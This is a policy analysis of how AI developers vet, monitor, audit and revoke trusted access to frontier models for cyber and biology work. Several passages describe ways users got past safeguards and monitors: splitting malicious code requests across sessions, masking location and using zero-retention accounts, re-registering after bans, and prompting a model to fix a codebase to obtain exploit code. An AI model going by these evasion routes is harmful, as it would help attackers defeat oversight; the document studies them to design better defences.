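Anthropic lets refused applicants to its security program reapply after seven days, and suggests doing so if something has changed or they have stronger evidence. Allowing people to reapply is valuable if most refusals are mistakes. In the broad-tier example, if all 500 honest people who were refused reapplied and the checks again refused 5 percent, about 25 would still lack access.

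Malicious applicants can try again too. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance of getting in at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>. After ten attempts it is 65 percent, so checks that stop nine out of ten malicious applicants on the first attempt would admit six or seven of the ten by the tenth. With two-day reviews and seven-day waits, ten attempts would take about 12 weeks.

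The attempts won't be fully independent. The estimate will be too high if a reviewer remembers the first application and refuses the second for the same reason, and too low if the applicant learns from each refusal. In 2007, for example, the NRC examiner told GAO's investigators what was wrong with their application and approved it four days after the last correction.

Making everyone wait longer would mostly burden honest applicants. A developer could instead keep the earlier applications, link them by person, company and account, and ask what has changed. Someone who forgot to attach a certificate could reapply the same day, while someone whose claimed employer had never heard of him would wait longer and get a different reviewer. The developer can say which document is missing without explaining how it detected a forged one. This works only if the identity check can recognize a returning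 applicant under a new name.

### Promises about security

Attestations like those Anthropic requires about devices and background checks help with honest companies, because an administrator who has to confirm a control may discover that it is missing. They also make it easier to justify removing a company that lied. But they don't stop a dishonest company from being approved, as GAO's investigators showed when they promised to return machines to an office that didn't exist.

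Professional evidence doesn't always fill this gap. An in-house team may submit an outside auditor's security report, but a testing firm's credit for finding a software flaw doesn't show that the firm protects its own systems.

When a developer's own software can't enforce a condition, the developer could accept an attestation in the broad tier and request proof in the small ones, such as a current list of managed devices or confirmation from the company that carries out the background checks. A reviewer could examine this evidence for every applicant if there were 200 of them. If there were 10,000, the developer could check a random sample, so that any company making a false statement would run some risk of being asked to prove it.

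## How should use be audited after approval?

Once a chipmaking machine reaches an approved factory, its maker can't see what the factory produces with it, and US officials rely on records and occasional on-site reviews. An AI model, by contrast, stays on computers that the developer or its cloud partners run, so every request passes through those computers. If someone keeps the logs, a reviewer can look up what an approved user asked and what the model answered.

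But logs don't show what the user did with the model's output. A tester can copy an exploit written for one client's server and use it against another company, and the log will contain only the legitimate request. An approved user who runs dozens of agents also produces far more text than any reviewer could read. The developer therefore has to decide how long to keep the logs, who may read them and which parts to review closely.

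### Watching instead of blocking

On an ordinary account, a classifier stops a risky request before the model answers it. For approved members, developers let more of these requests through and try to catch misuse afterward. Anthropic requires members of its Cyber Verification Program to accept data retention and, by default, human review of automated safety flags. Presumably, some requests that would be refused on an ordinary account are flagged instead.

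Reviewing flagged use afterward works well for honest members, because a false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes and doesn't interrupt a penetration test. But it can come too late to stop an attack. In one break-in that Anthropic describes, the attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A reviewer who read the flag the next morning could only have helped prevent later attacks.

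Monitoring can reasonably replace blocking when the harm from one successful misuse is limited or repairable. When a single misuse could be catastrophic, the developer should keep blocking, even for members it trusts.

### How long developers keep the logs

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days for its Mythos-class models, which include the public Fable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work.

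By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

Even under *zero data retention* (ZDR), Anthropic can keep a flagged session for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*. Ordinary ZDR doesn't cover Mythos-class models, but Anthropic has exempted some organizations from the retention rule. Those organizations can also use every model in the Cyber Verification Program without retention, but only for internal work.

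Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, can't yet support human review of flags. Only organizations exempt from that review can therefore use the program there, while companies willing to accept it have to wait.

OpenAI keeps logs of API requests for up to 30 days by default, but approved customers can choose zero data retention (ZDR). If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can withdraw that option for particular models after notifying the customer in writing. It can then keep flagged content and have people read it. An honest customer may need the notice to meet its own obligations, but the notice also lets a dishonest customer stop misusing the model before OpenAI starts keeping flagged content.

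The table compares the main arrangements, including two newer ones that leave the logs with the customer.

| Arrangement | Where prompts and outputs stay | Who handles a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, standard for Mythos-class models | With Anthropic or the cloud provider, for 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic, older ZDR | Nowhere, unless flagged or legally required | Anthropic, which may keep the session for up to two years |
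| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud storage, if it chooses | The customer's staff, if it chooses |
| OpenAI, standard | With OpenAI, for up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | The customer; OpenAI sees only the type and severity |

Anthropic normally deletes prompts after thirty days, so when a laboratory renews a six-month High-risk Use grant, its prompts from the first five months will usually be gone. A reviewer who waits for the renewal can check only the last month, when the laboratory knows the review is coming. To cover the whole period, the developer has to review logs every month, or at least keep a monthly summary of what each project worked on.

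### The confidentiality objection

A penetration tester's prompts may describe an unpatched flaw in a bank's payment system, and a law firm's may contain privileged documents. Anthropic predicted in a risk report that data retention would be "unpopular with customers" but called it essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

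Storing the data creates practical problems for companies. They told Anthropic that each new firm holding their data means notifying customers and rewriting contracts, and that strict rules govern who may see material such as drug-safety reports. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* says that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms have been unable to adopt the models because storing the data violates privacy rules, including the EU's data protection regulation. That overstates the legal problem, because the regulation doesn't forbid all storage.

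Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) in September, after consultations with more than 100 companies. Under EFS, a customer can store its usage logs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop biological or cyber weapons. The systems send flags directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the traffic.

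Anthropic hasn't yet made EFS generally available. When it announced EFS, it promised eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 until EFS was ready. For those customers, it temporarily gave up the cross-session monitoring it had called essential three months earlier.

OpenAI announced its own system, Private Safety Processing, in August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was then testing it with early customers. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and give OpenAI only a narrow signal about the kind of activity involved. OpenAI can use the signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and may share the underlying content if it wants to appeal.

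These designs work best when the customer is the victim. Suppose someone steals a bank employee's credentials and uses them at night to look for flaws in other companies' software. The bank receives the alert, sees that the employee was asleep and cuts off the account. The bank wants the abuse to stop, and its staff can judge the evidence better than an outsider.

If the owner of a small testing firm is secretly selling access, the alert under EFS may go to that owner. Drug wholesalers had a similar conflict of interest when they had to report their own customers' suspicious orders, though they stood to lose only a sale. OpenAI's design handles this case better because OpenAI learns that something is wrong. But without seeing the content, it can't easily tell a crime from a false alarm, and an honest firm may have to reveal a client's secrets to clear its name.

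Even an honest firm may be slow to respond to alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to provide the staff to review them. A large bank already has people watching alerts around the clock, but a firm with six testers may not see a weekend alert until Monday.

Customer-held logs work well for large employers in regulated industries. In tiers with relaxed safeguards, the developer should also learn the type and severity of every serious alert, require a response within a fixed time, and reserve the right to send someone to read the logs if the response is unconvincing. It also needs to detect missing logs, because a customer that controls the storage may be able to delete them.

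### What five biology cases revealed

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its models for work that could support the development of biological weapons. It withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, and did not assert that they intended harm. The users had evaded Anthropic's regional blocks on Claude. Anthropic had not yet opened its life-science program, so the cases show what monitoring can reveal about biological research, but not how vetted members behave.

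The first investigation began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Such research can help vaccine designers as well as weapon makers. The application suggested that civilians would do the research, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists. The platform disguised their location, used a ZDR service to hide what they asked, and used a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse.

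In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Most of the help was with planning studies and analyzing data, the kind of help thousands of biologists request every day. Together, the messages described a plan to work on a virus with greater pandemic potential. Anthropic's classifiers had confined the work to its weakest models, and the company estimated that those models gave limited help.

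The third user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the project aimed to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's defenses against the immune system. The account also turned out to be shared by more than a dozen unrelated customers through a reseller.

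The last two cases concerned toxins, which can be turned into medicines or poisons. The classifiers hardly interfered with this expert work on new molecules, because Anthropic had built them mainly to keep novices away from known weapons. In one case, the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of a toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports. On its own, that request could pass for ordinary editing, but anyone who had seen the earlier sessions would want to know what the researcher was hiding and from whom.

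Attackers also divide cyber work into smaller requests. Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests for obviously malicious code from an Iranian operator described in the same report. The safeguards were less consistent when he split the work into small web-development tasks over several sessions.

Patterns can also mislead reviewers. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Reviewers who treated every such link as proof of a weapons program would usually have been wrong.

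### What outsiders doubted

It is unclear how close any of the five projects came to a weapon. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate and chose caution because missing a real threat could have such serious consequences. Andrew Weber, a former US defense official who read the report before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced models. His description goes further than Anthropic's findings, which did not establish that anyone was developing a weapon.

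Weber and the microbiologist Susan Monarez, the two outside reviewers Volz quotes, supported the findings. Other experts can't check them because Anthropic withheld the necessary details. It had a decent reason, since naming innocent scientists could ruin them. But it also concluded from the cases that it needed data retention, which it had already introduced over its customers' objections, and trusted-user programs, which it was about to introduce. An independent reviewer with access to the logs could give the public better grounds for accepting that conclusion.

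US Representative Greg Casar, according to Common Dreams, objected to the arrangement itself: "Right now, we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction." The cases partly support him, because Anthropic decided what to look for, whom to ban and what to publish, and another developer could have decided not to look.

The bans had limited effect in the first case. The platform's operator regained access within days, and within weeks he was using consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. His customers continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention (ZDR). Logging most customers is much less useful if a determined user can move to an account without logs.

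### When one account serves many strangers

Resold access is also a problem outside biology. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that obtained AI models through resellers and used Claude to run dating apps it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas chatted with at least 25,000 people. Chinese AI laboratories also used proxy services to access Claude so they could train their own models on its answers. These services opened thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen credit cards.

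Neither case shows that anyone is reselling vetted accounts. But an approved customer could presumably charge more for an account with relaxed safeguards than a reseller can for an ordinary one.

Signs of resale appear across many requests rather than in a single one. The account in the poxvirus case exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days for unrelated customers, and its logins came through proxies that a banned network of accounts had also used. In a testing firm with five approved users, a reviewer could check for activity at all hours, requests in unexpected languages, and targets that belong to none of the firm's clients. None of these signs proves resale, because the firm may have won a contract abroad, but they give the reviewer something specific to ask about.

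Companies that build products on Claude can help Anthropic audit use by assigning an identifier to each of their users. Anthropic makes this optional and recommends scrambling the identifiers cryptographically to protect privacy. If one of a product's 500 users misbehaves, Anthropic can identify the account without learning the person's name. The AI developer could require these identifiers for approved products in a relaxed tier.

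### What a random sample would catch

A developer that can't read everything might review a random sample. Suppose it reviews 2 percent of all sessions, and one member has 10 abusive sessions among thousands of honest ones. Each abusive session has a 98 percent chance of escaping review, so the chance that reviewers see at least one is

1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup> ≈ 18 percent.

The chance of detecting the member would reach 50 percent only after about 34 abusive sessions. To have a 90 percent chance of catching someone after only 10 abusive sessions, the developer would have to review about 21 percent of all sessions, roughly ten times as many.

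Even 18 percent is too optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers recognize every abusive session they read. In the biology cases, many individual sessions looked like ordinary science. If reviewers recognize only half of the abusive sessions, the chance falls to about 10 percent.

Targeted review does much better when the targeting works. If an automated monitor has a 50% chance of flagging each abusive session, the chance that it misses all ten is less than one in a thousand. But this assumes the sessions are independent, and an attacker who has learned to avoid the monitor once will probably avoid it in all ten.

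The developer therefore still needs some random review, mainly to find out what the monitor misses. It should select some members at random and read a month of each member's work, rather than isolated sessions from everyone. A given abuser is less likely to be selected that way, but if he is, the reviewer sees the whole pattern.

### Inspecting past violators more often

Audits can also discourage abuse that they don't catch. When the economist Winston Harrington studied US pollution control, regulators rarely inspected factories or fined violators, yet most factories seemed to comply most of the time. His paper *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) showed how a regulator could achieve this by treating firms differently according to their records.

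In Harrington's model, the regulator divides firms into two groups. It seldom inspects firms in the first group, and moves a firm to the second if it finds a violation. It inspects the second group more often and may impose larger fines there. A firm in the second group that passes an inspection has a chance of returning to the first. Firms in the second group therefore have reason to obey both to avoid fines and for the chance to escape the extra inspections.

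The second reason can matter more than the first. Take a simple version in which the first group pays no fines and one clean inspection is enough to return to it. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be the monthly chances of inspection in the two groups, *F* the fine in the second, and *δ* the discount factor, which is the value today of one dollar a month from now. A firm in the second group will follow a rule as long as the monthly cost of doing so is below

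*p*<sub>2</sub>*F* × [1 + *δp*<sub>2</sub> / (1 − *δ* + *δp*<sub>1</sub>)].

Suppose the monthly chance of inspection is 2 percent in one group and 20 percent in the other, the fine is 10, and the discount factor is 0.95. Even at the 20 percent rate, the expected fine is only 2 a month, so a firm that thought only about the fine would ignore any rule that cost more than 2 to follow. In the two-group system, it will follow rules that cost up to about 7.5.

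An AI developer could use this approach for ordinary rule-breaking. If a member let an unlisted employee use a seat, the developer could check that member's user list every month until it passed. Almost all the inspection effort would then go to members that had already broken a rule.

In this version of the model, however, firms in the first group break the rules until the regulator catches them, then comply until they return to that group. Harrington's regulator can tolerate this because it wants to reduce total pollution at low cost. A developer can tolerate it for late paperwork, but not for work on a pandemic virus, where the first violation may cause serious harm. In the most dangerous tiers, every member should start in the frequently inspected group.

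### What a member has to lose

A developer can't usually fine its members, but it can take away access that they value. Suppose access is worth 10 a month to a testing firm, in any unit, and the monthly discount factor is again 0.95. The value of keeping access from next month onward is

10 × 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) = 190.

The firm can now misuse the model for a gain of 19. If the developer catches it, the firm keeps the 19 but permanently loses its access, which is worth 190. The expected loss is 190 times the chance of detection, so the firm gains on average from misuse only if that chance is below 19/190, or 10 percent.

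If the misuse takes ten sessions, the 2 percent sample would just about deter it, as long as reviewers recognized the misuse when they read it. If it takes five, the chance of detection is 9.6 percent and the firm can expect a slight gain from misuse. If it takes only one, the same sample deters misuse only when the gain is below 3.8.

The calculation also assumes that removal is permanent. If the firm could return under a new name after missing three months, it would lose only about 27, and the developer would need a detection rate above 70 percent. The operator in the first biology case returned within days, so he lost almost nothing.

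The threat of losing access won't deter someone who needs it only once, such as an extortionist who needs a single working exploit or a government laboratory that needs one answer, even if detection is certain. Prosecution or an indemnity could still deter such a user, but only if they gave their real name and are located where a court can reach them.

Audits deter established firms much better than they deter newcomers, because a firm that expects years of contracts has a strong reason to behave, while a newly registered company may exist for only one job. For newcomers, the developer has to rely more on checks before approval, blocking the worst requests, and close review during the first weeks, when there is still time to limit the damage.

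### An audit schedule by tier

The table gives a suggested schedule for three tiers. The broad tier covers ordinary defensive work, the middle tier covers penetration testing or a research team's general work, and the top tier covers attacks on critical systems or a single high-risk biology project.

| | Broad tier | Middle tier | Top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log review | Automated monitoring; a month's work from 2% of members, chosen at random each month | The same, plus a month's work from every member at least once a year | Every member's work each month, compared with its approved plan |
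| Security evidence | Proof from a random sample each year | Proof from every member each year | Proof every six months |
| Interviews | After an unexplained flag | Once a year, with the team leader | At every renewal, with the people who use the model |
| Site visits | None | If the evidence conflicts | Once a year for laboratories; for other members, if the evidence conflicts |
| Independent auditor | Tests the developer's monitoring | Also reads logs that the developer can't | Also repeats a sample of the developer's reviews |

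Customs authorities revisit their trusted traders every three or four years, but a member of an AI program can change its staff, clients and the model it uses within a few months. Frequent checks are also much cheaper for the developer, which can review logs without a site visit.

If the broad tier had 10,000 members and the top tier had 200, reviewers would check 200 members from each tier every month, a sample of the broad tier and everyone in the top tier. At two hours per review, this would take 800 hours a month, or about five full-time reviewers. The top tier would receive half of that time with only 2 percent of the members, which seems right given what its members can do.

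Within a tier, how often a member is reviewed should depend partly on the risks considered at application, because those risks continue after approval. When Anthropic considers applications, it takes into account the risk that a government could compel access, and it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. New members also need early reviews, perhaps after two weeks and again after six.

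An interview is most useful when the reviewer prepares for it using the logs. The reviewer could choose three sessions, ask the tester who ran them to explain the work, and then ask the client whether it had authorized that work. A real tester can usually answer in a few minutes, but someone who has been selling access won't know why a buyer asked about a hospital in another country. If the member keeps its own logs, the reviewer could choose dates and ask the member to open those sessions during the call.

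A visitor to a laboratory can check whether the researchers on the user list still work there, whether the equipment fits the approved project, and whether the person responsible for supervising AI use has ever looked at the records.

An independent auditor could answer part of the confidentiality objection. A bank that can't show its logs to Anthropic or OpenAI may be able to show them to an auditor who is bound by professional secrecy and reports only whether the work matched the approval. The developer should choose the auditor, or at least approve the choice, because an auditor whom the member selects and pays has a reason to be lenient.

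The auditor should also test the developer. With the developer's permission but without its reviewers' knowledge, the auditor could stage ten abusive sessions on each of 50 test accounts and count how many accounts the reviewers catch within a month. If they catch nine, the detection rate is about 18 percent. The deterrence calculation depends on this rate, which the developer would otherwise have to guess.

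## When and how should access be withdrawn?

When BIS removed the South Korean chip factories from its validated end-user list, the factories kept the machines they had already received. An AI developer, by contrast, can stop all further use of its model almost at once. OpenAI tells customers that a change in a project's access can take up to 15 minutes to apply.

Withdrawing access quickly doesn't take back what the user already has. An exploit saved on a laptop still works after the account closes, a program that an agent has installed on a victim's server keeps running, and a scientist who has learned how a virus could escape antibodies still knows it.

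In security work, the developer can sometimes undo part of the harm. If it has the logs, it can see which flaw the model exploited and warn the software's maker, and the exploit becomes much less useful once users install the patch. Slow withdrawal is most harmful in the highest tier, where each further answer can do the most damage.

Acting too quickly has a cost too. A penetration tester who loses access halfway through a job may leave test accounts and other openings in the client's systems. Suppose a warning sign means that an account has an intruder with probability *q*. While the developer investigates, an intruder who keeps access would do harm *H*, and an honest member without access would lose *C*. The developer should cut off access when *qH* > (1 − *q*)*C*, or

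*q* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If *H* is four times *C*, as it might be in a broad defensive tier, the developer should cut a member off once *q* exceeds 20 percent. If *H* is 99 times *C*, the threshold falls to 1 percent. But about 99 of every 100 members cut off at that level of suspicion will be honest, so the developer needs a quick way to let them back in.

### What the terms allow

OpenAI may suspend or terminate a security member's access without a refund, in its sole discretion, if it considers this necessary to protect its services "or its business". Protecting its business could cover a great deal besides stopping misuse. The biology program has the same clause. OpenAI may also take milder steps, such as asking for more documents or adding conditions, but it doesn't have to try them first.

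Anthropic also keeps sole discretion to withdraw access, but it may do so only "if we see activity that violates our policies". An Anthropic approval email that one customer posted online, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), adds another ground: activity outside the uses the customer described. A firm could therefore lose access over legitimate work it forgot to mention.

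Anthropic's general commercial terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas (2026), also allow it to suspend service for reasons unrelated to the customer's behavior, such as when the law forbids the service or would make it much more expensive to provide. The terms exclude liability for the customer's losses, so a testing firm that loses a contract because of a mistaken suspension could find it hard to recover the money.

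### What members hear, and whom they can ask

When an individual's plan or security settings no longer qualify for Daybreak, OpenAI sends the member a notice explaining which requirement they don't meet. For other decisions, it tells members to follow the instructions in the notice. Its support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

Anthropic gives approved members a form for contesting a blocked request and promises that its team will review the block. But the program's rules describe no appeal for members whose access Anthropic withdraws.

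People whose ordinary accounts are banned can appeal. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and reversed about 1,700 bans, or roughly 3 percent of the number of appeals. Most of the other bans may well have been right, since spammers and fraudsters can appeal too, but Anthropic was judging its own decisions. It has since begun letting some users whose accounts it has flagged verify their identity instead of losing access entirely, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*.

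Withdrawing access by mistake can stop a whole company's work. In April 2026, Anthropic cut off an organization with more than 60 accounts, and the customer complained that he had received no explanation and could appeal only through a web form. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic later restored the service and that the only apparent reason for the ban was a false alarm. These were ordinary accounts, but the problem would be more urgent for a security firm that lost access during a client's emergency.

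### The members who lost Daybreak in August

The clearest published case of withdrawal from a vetted program involved no accusation of misuse. On August 19, 2026, individual members of Daybreak Blue lost their access. OpenAI describes Daybreak Blue as its defensive tier and the only one that individuals can now apply for. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one member writes that he had been approved eight days earlier, and another had used the program for more than a month. Several had received no warning.

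OpenAI replied in the thread that a technical issue had affected a limited number of users, who would have to verify their identity again. Some of them then failed the new check or could not start it. One reported that he was rejected three times and then blocked from trying again. Support told another member that it could not restore his earlier result or change the new one.

OpenAI has since apologized and called the disruption its own error. Its explanation is that it "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and removed access from the affected accounts. This could mean that the original checks were faulty, in which case OpenAI had good reason to repeat them and may have been right to refuse some people the second time. But the members couldn't tell whether they had failed a sound check or met another fault. (People who regained access easily had little reason to post,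 so the thread doesn't show how many were shut out for good.)

OpenAI could have handled this better without approving anyone it doubted. It could have sent the emails before removing access, given each member a date for the new check, and had a person review every case where a previously approved member failed.

### Matching the response to the reason

Instead of permanently removing a member, a developer can *narrow* access, for example by closing one project or moving the member to a lower tier. It can also *pause* a single login for a few minutes or hours while someone looks into a warning. OpenAI and Anthropic already let administrators turn on relaxed safeguards for particular projects, workspaces or roles, so narrowing should be technically easy.

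The table suggests a response to each of the main grounds for withdrawal.

| Ground | First response | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| False application | Suspension | Revocation for a deliberate lie about something important; a correction for an honest mistake |
| Changed ownership or purpose | Narrowing to the models and uses already approved | A new review, then renewed approval or revocation |
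| Failed security condition | Pause for the affected accounts | Return after the repair; suspension for repeated failures |
| Compromised credentials | Immediate pause for the login, and narrowing for related accounts | New credentials, a review of the logs and warnings to possible victims |
| Misuse | Narrowing for a minor breach; suspension for a serious one | Revocation if a reviewer confirms serious misuse; a report to the authorities if there may be a crime or a danger to life |
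| Expiry | Return to ordinary access | Renewal, or a short extension if the developer is late with a low-risk application |
| New policy or law | As much notice as the risk and the law allow | Time to adapt, and no mark against the member |

A change of ownership is a difficult case because the people using the model may stay the same. After SpaceX acquired Cursor, the maker of a popular coding tool, OpenAI decided to stop supplying Cursor with models. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before, and that OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days from August 28 to November 12, but withheld future models in the meantime.

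This was an ordinary supply contract, but the combination would also suit many vetted members. The customer has time to find a replacement, and the new owner gets nothing more capable than the old one had. If the developer had relaxed its safeguards for the customer, though, 76 days would be too long to wait before checking who now controlled the accounts.

OpenAI and SpaceX also compete, since SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI. A provider's reasons for withdrawing a competitor's access deserve some outside scrutiny, even when they are good. European law may not help a customer in Cursor's position. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026), the EU's cloud-switching rules protect customers who leave a provider but not those whom a provider drops.

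Security failures often need less drastic treatment. An individual member loses Daybreak approval after turning off the required account protection or removing the last qualifying hardware key. Fixing the settings doesn't restore access. The member must verify their identity and apply again, with no guarantee of approval. The identity check is defensible because someone who had taken over the account might have changed the settings. But once the member has passed it, a full new review of their work adds little and creates another chance of wrongly refusing them.

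A developer can usually give notice when it changes its own policy. OpenAI, for example, gave existing individual members until October 1 to meet its hardware-key rule. Developers have less control over legal requirements. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for all users to comply with a US order, and a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers regained access to one of them first, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

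Whenever a developer suspends a member's access, it should immediately preserve the relevant logs, which an innocent member may need as much as the developer does. Under a 30-day retention rule, evidence from the start of a dispute could disappear before anyone hears the appeal.

### A stolen login during a ransomware attack

Suppose a testing firm with eight approved users is helping a hospital recover from ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. The firm's access tier allows exploit development. One tester has connected her laptop to the hospital's network, where the intruder is still active. The intruder copies her session token, the data that keeps her logged in. At 2:10 on Saturday morning, someone on an unfamiliar network uses the token to ask for exploits against two other hospitals.

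The developer's monitor pauses that session automatically, and a reviewer on night duty has 15 minutes to confirm or lift the pause. She sees that the tester's account is also active from the first hospital, so two people seem to be using it at once. She can't tell whether someone stole the login or the tester shared it. Either way the token has to be revoked, so she ends all of the tester's sessions without waiting for a manager.

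She must also decide what to do about the other seven users. Suspending the whole firm would cut off its help when the hospital needs it most, but doing nothing is risky because the intruder may have a second token. She moves all seven to the defensive tier and gives them new logins. They can still analyze the malware and search the hospital's records for traces of the attack, but nobody can use the firm's accounts to write exploits.

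By 3:00 the reviewer has called the firm's security contact at the number in its application, because the intruder may be reading the firm's email. A written notice follows within the hour. It identifies the login and lists the times, network addresses and general type of request. It also states which condition the activity seems to have broken, what the firm can still do, and how to reply, but leaves out how the monitor recognized the intruder. Meanwhile, the developer warns the two targeted hospitals and checks whether the model produced a working exploit before the pause. If it did, the software's maker also needs to know.

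At 6:00 the firm asks for an exception so it can use an exploit to test whether the hospital has fixed the vulnerability the intruder used. A senior reviewer has two hours to decide. He allows one named tester to run only that test, only on the hospital's own systems, using a clean laptop and a new login. A colleague watches the session live. If the reviewer could not trust any of the firm's accounts, he could help the hospital find another approved firm.

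Ordinary account recovery would be too slow in an emergency. OpenAI makes a user who has lost every login method wait 48 hours after entering a recovery key. That protects the account from thieves, but a hospital without patient records can't easily wait two days. A second registered hardware key avoids the delay, so a firm that does emergency work should have one.

Within 24 hours of the pause, a reviewer who took no part in the first decision examines the firm's reply. The laptop's records show an unknown program reading the token at 1:52, and the hospital confirms that the tester was working on its systems all night. Theft is now much more likely than sharing. The firm replaces the laptop, issues new logins to all eight users and identifies the sessions that were not its own. On Monday the developer restores the full tier, with weekly log reviews for a month, and requires the firm to keep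 approved laptops off infected networks.

If the firm gave no convincing answer, exploit development would stay suspended, and after 14 days a senior panel would have to restore it, revoke it, or extend the suspension and explain why in writing. If the logs showed that the tester had been selling her login, the developer would revoke her access permanently and report her to the police. The firm could also lose its approval, depending on what its managers knew and how well they had supervised her.

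### How much discretion should developers keep?

A developer that had to prove its case before acting would often act too late. DEA's lawyers asked for more evidence while a doctor the agency could have suspended kept his registration. A detailed explanation can also help an attacker learn which behavior to avoid next time. Anthropic receives tens of thousands of appeals every six months, many presumably from people who did break the rules, so it can hardly give every banned user a hearing.

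The last argument is much weaker for vetted members, because there are far fewer of them and the developer already knows who they are. Suppose the higher tiers have 1,000 members and the developer suspends 5 percent of them each year. If all 50 appealed and each appeal took ten hours, the total would be 500 hours, or about three months of one person's work. A developer with the staff to vet these members can handle that workload.

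A developer can also keep sensitive details secret and still tell a member what went wrong. The firm in the example needed to know which login had caused the problem and when, so that it could compare the times with its own records, but it didn't need to know how the monitor worked. Some biology cases will be harder, because even describing the dangerous request could reveal something hazardous. In those cases, the developer could show the full evidence to a cleared outside expert and give the member a summary.

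An honest member that isn't told why it lost access can't correct a mistake or fix a weakness. Members also can't plan if they might lose access at any moment, with no date for a decision. A hospital's security team in that position would be sensible to keep an open-weight model ready, and the developer can't monitor how the team uses that model. Unlimited discretion could also make researchers afraid to criticize the company that controls their tools, even if it never punishes anyone for criticism.

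EU customs authorities can suspend a trader before they have established the facts, and AI developers could do the same with a member's access. Developers would have full discretion for the first 24 hours, when they know least and delay is most dangerous. After that, they would need more evidence the longer the suspension lasted, and someone other than the original reviewer would decide whether to continue it. The member would have a right to know the main reasons for the suspension and the date of the next decision.

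Developers should write these limits into their terms, because members can't rely on voluntary limits in an emergency. They should also publish how many vetted members they suspend, how many they reinstate and how long the decisions take. Anthropic's appeal figures cover banned accounts in general, so they don't show how long a verified security firm waits to regain access.

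## Who should do the clearing, and who is left out?

In the AI programs described so far, the developer approves, monitors and removes its own customers. The two main alternatives are for a shared body to issue credentials that several developers accept, or for a government to approve the users. The US government tried a crude version of the second in June 2026, when it decided by nationality who could use two of Anthropic's models.

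### The order that shut down Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, it shut off both models for everyone.

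The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's cyber safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Fable identified several vulnerabilities and, for one of them, wrote code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model. If Anthropic is right, the order kept foreigners from getting help from Fable that they could still get from a model anyone can download.

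Anthropic has an interest in making the problem look small, and officials may have had concerns they didn't share. Without published reasons, outsiders couldn't judge who was right. On June 18 a bipartisan group in the House demanded the legal justification for the order, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration among the security and technology companies that had lost access.

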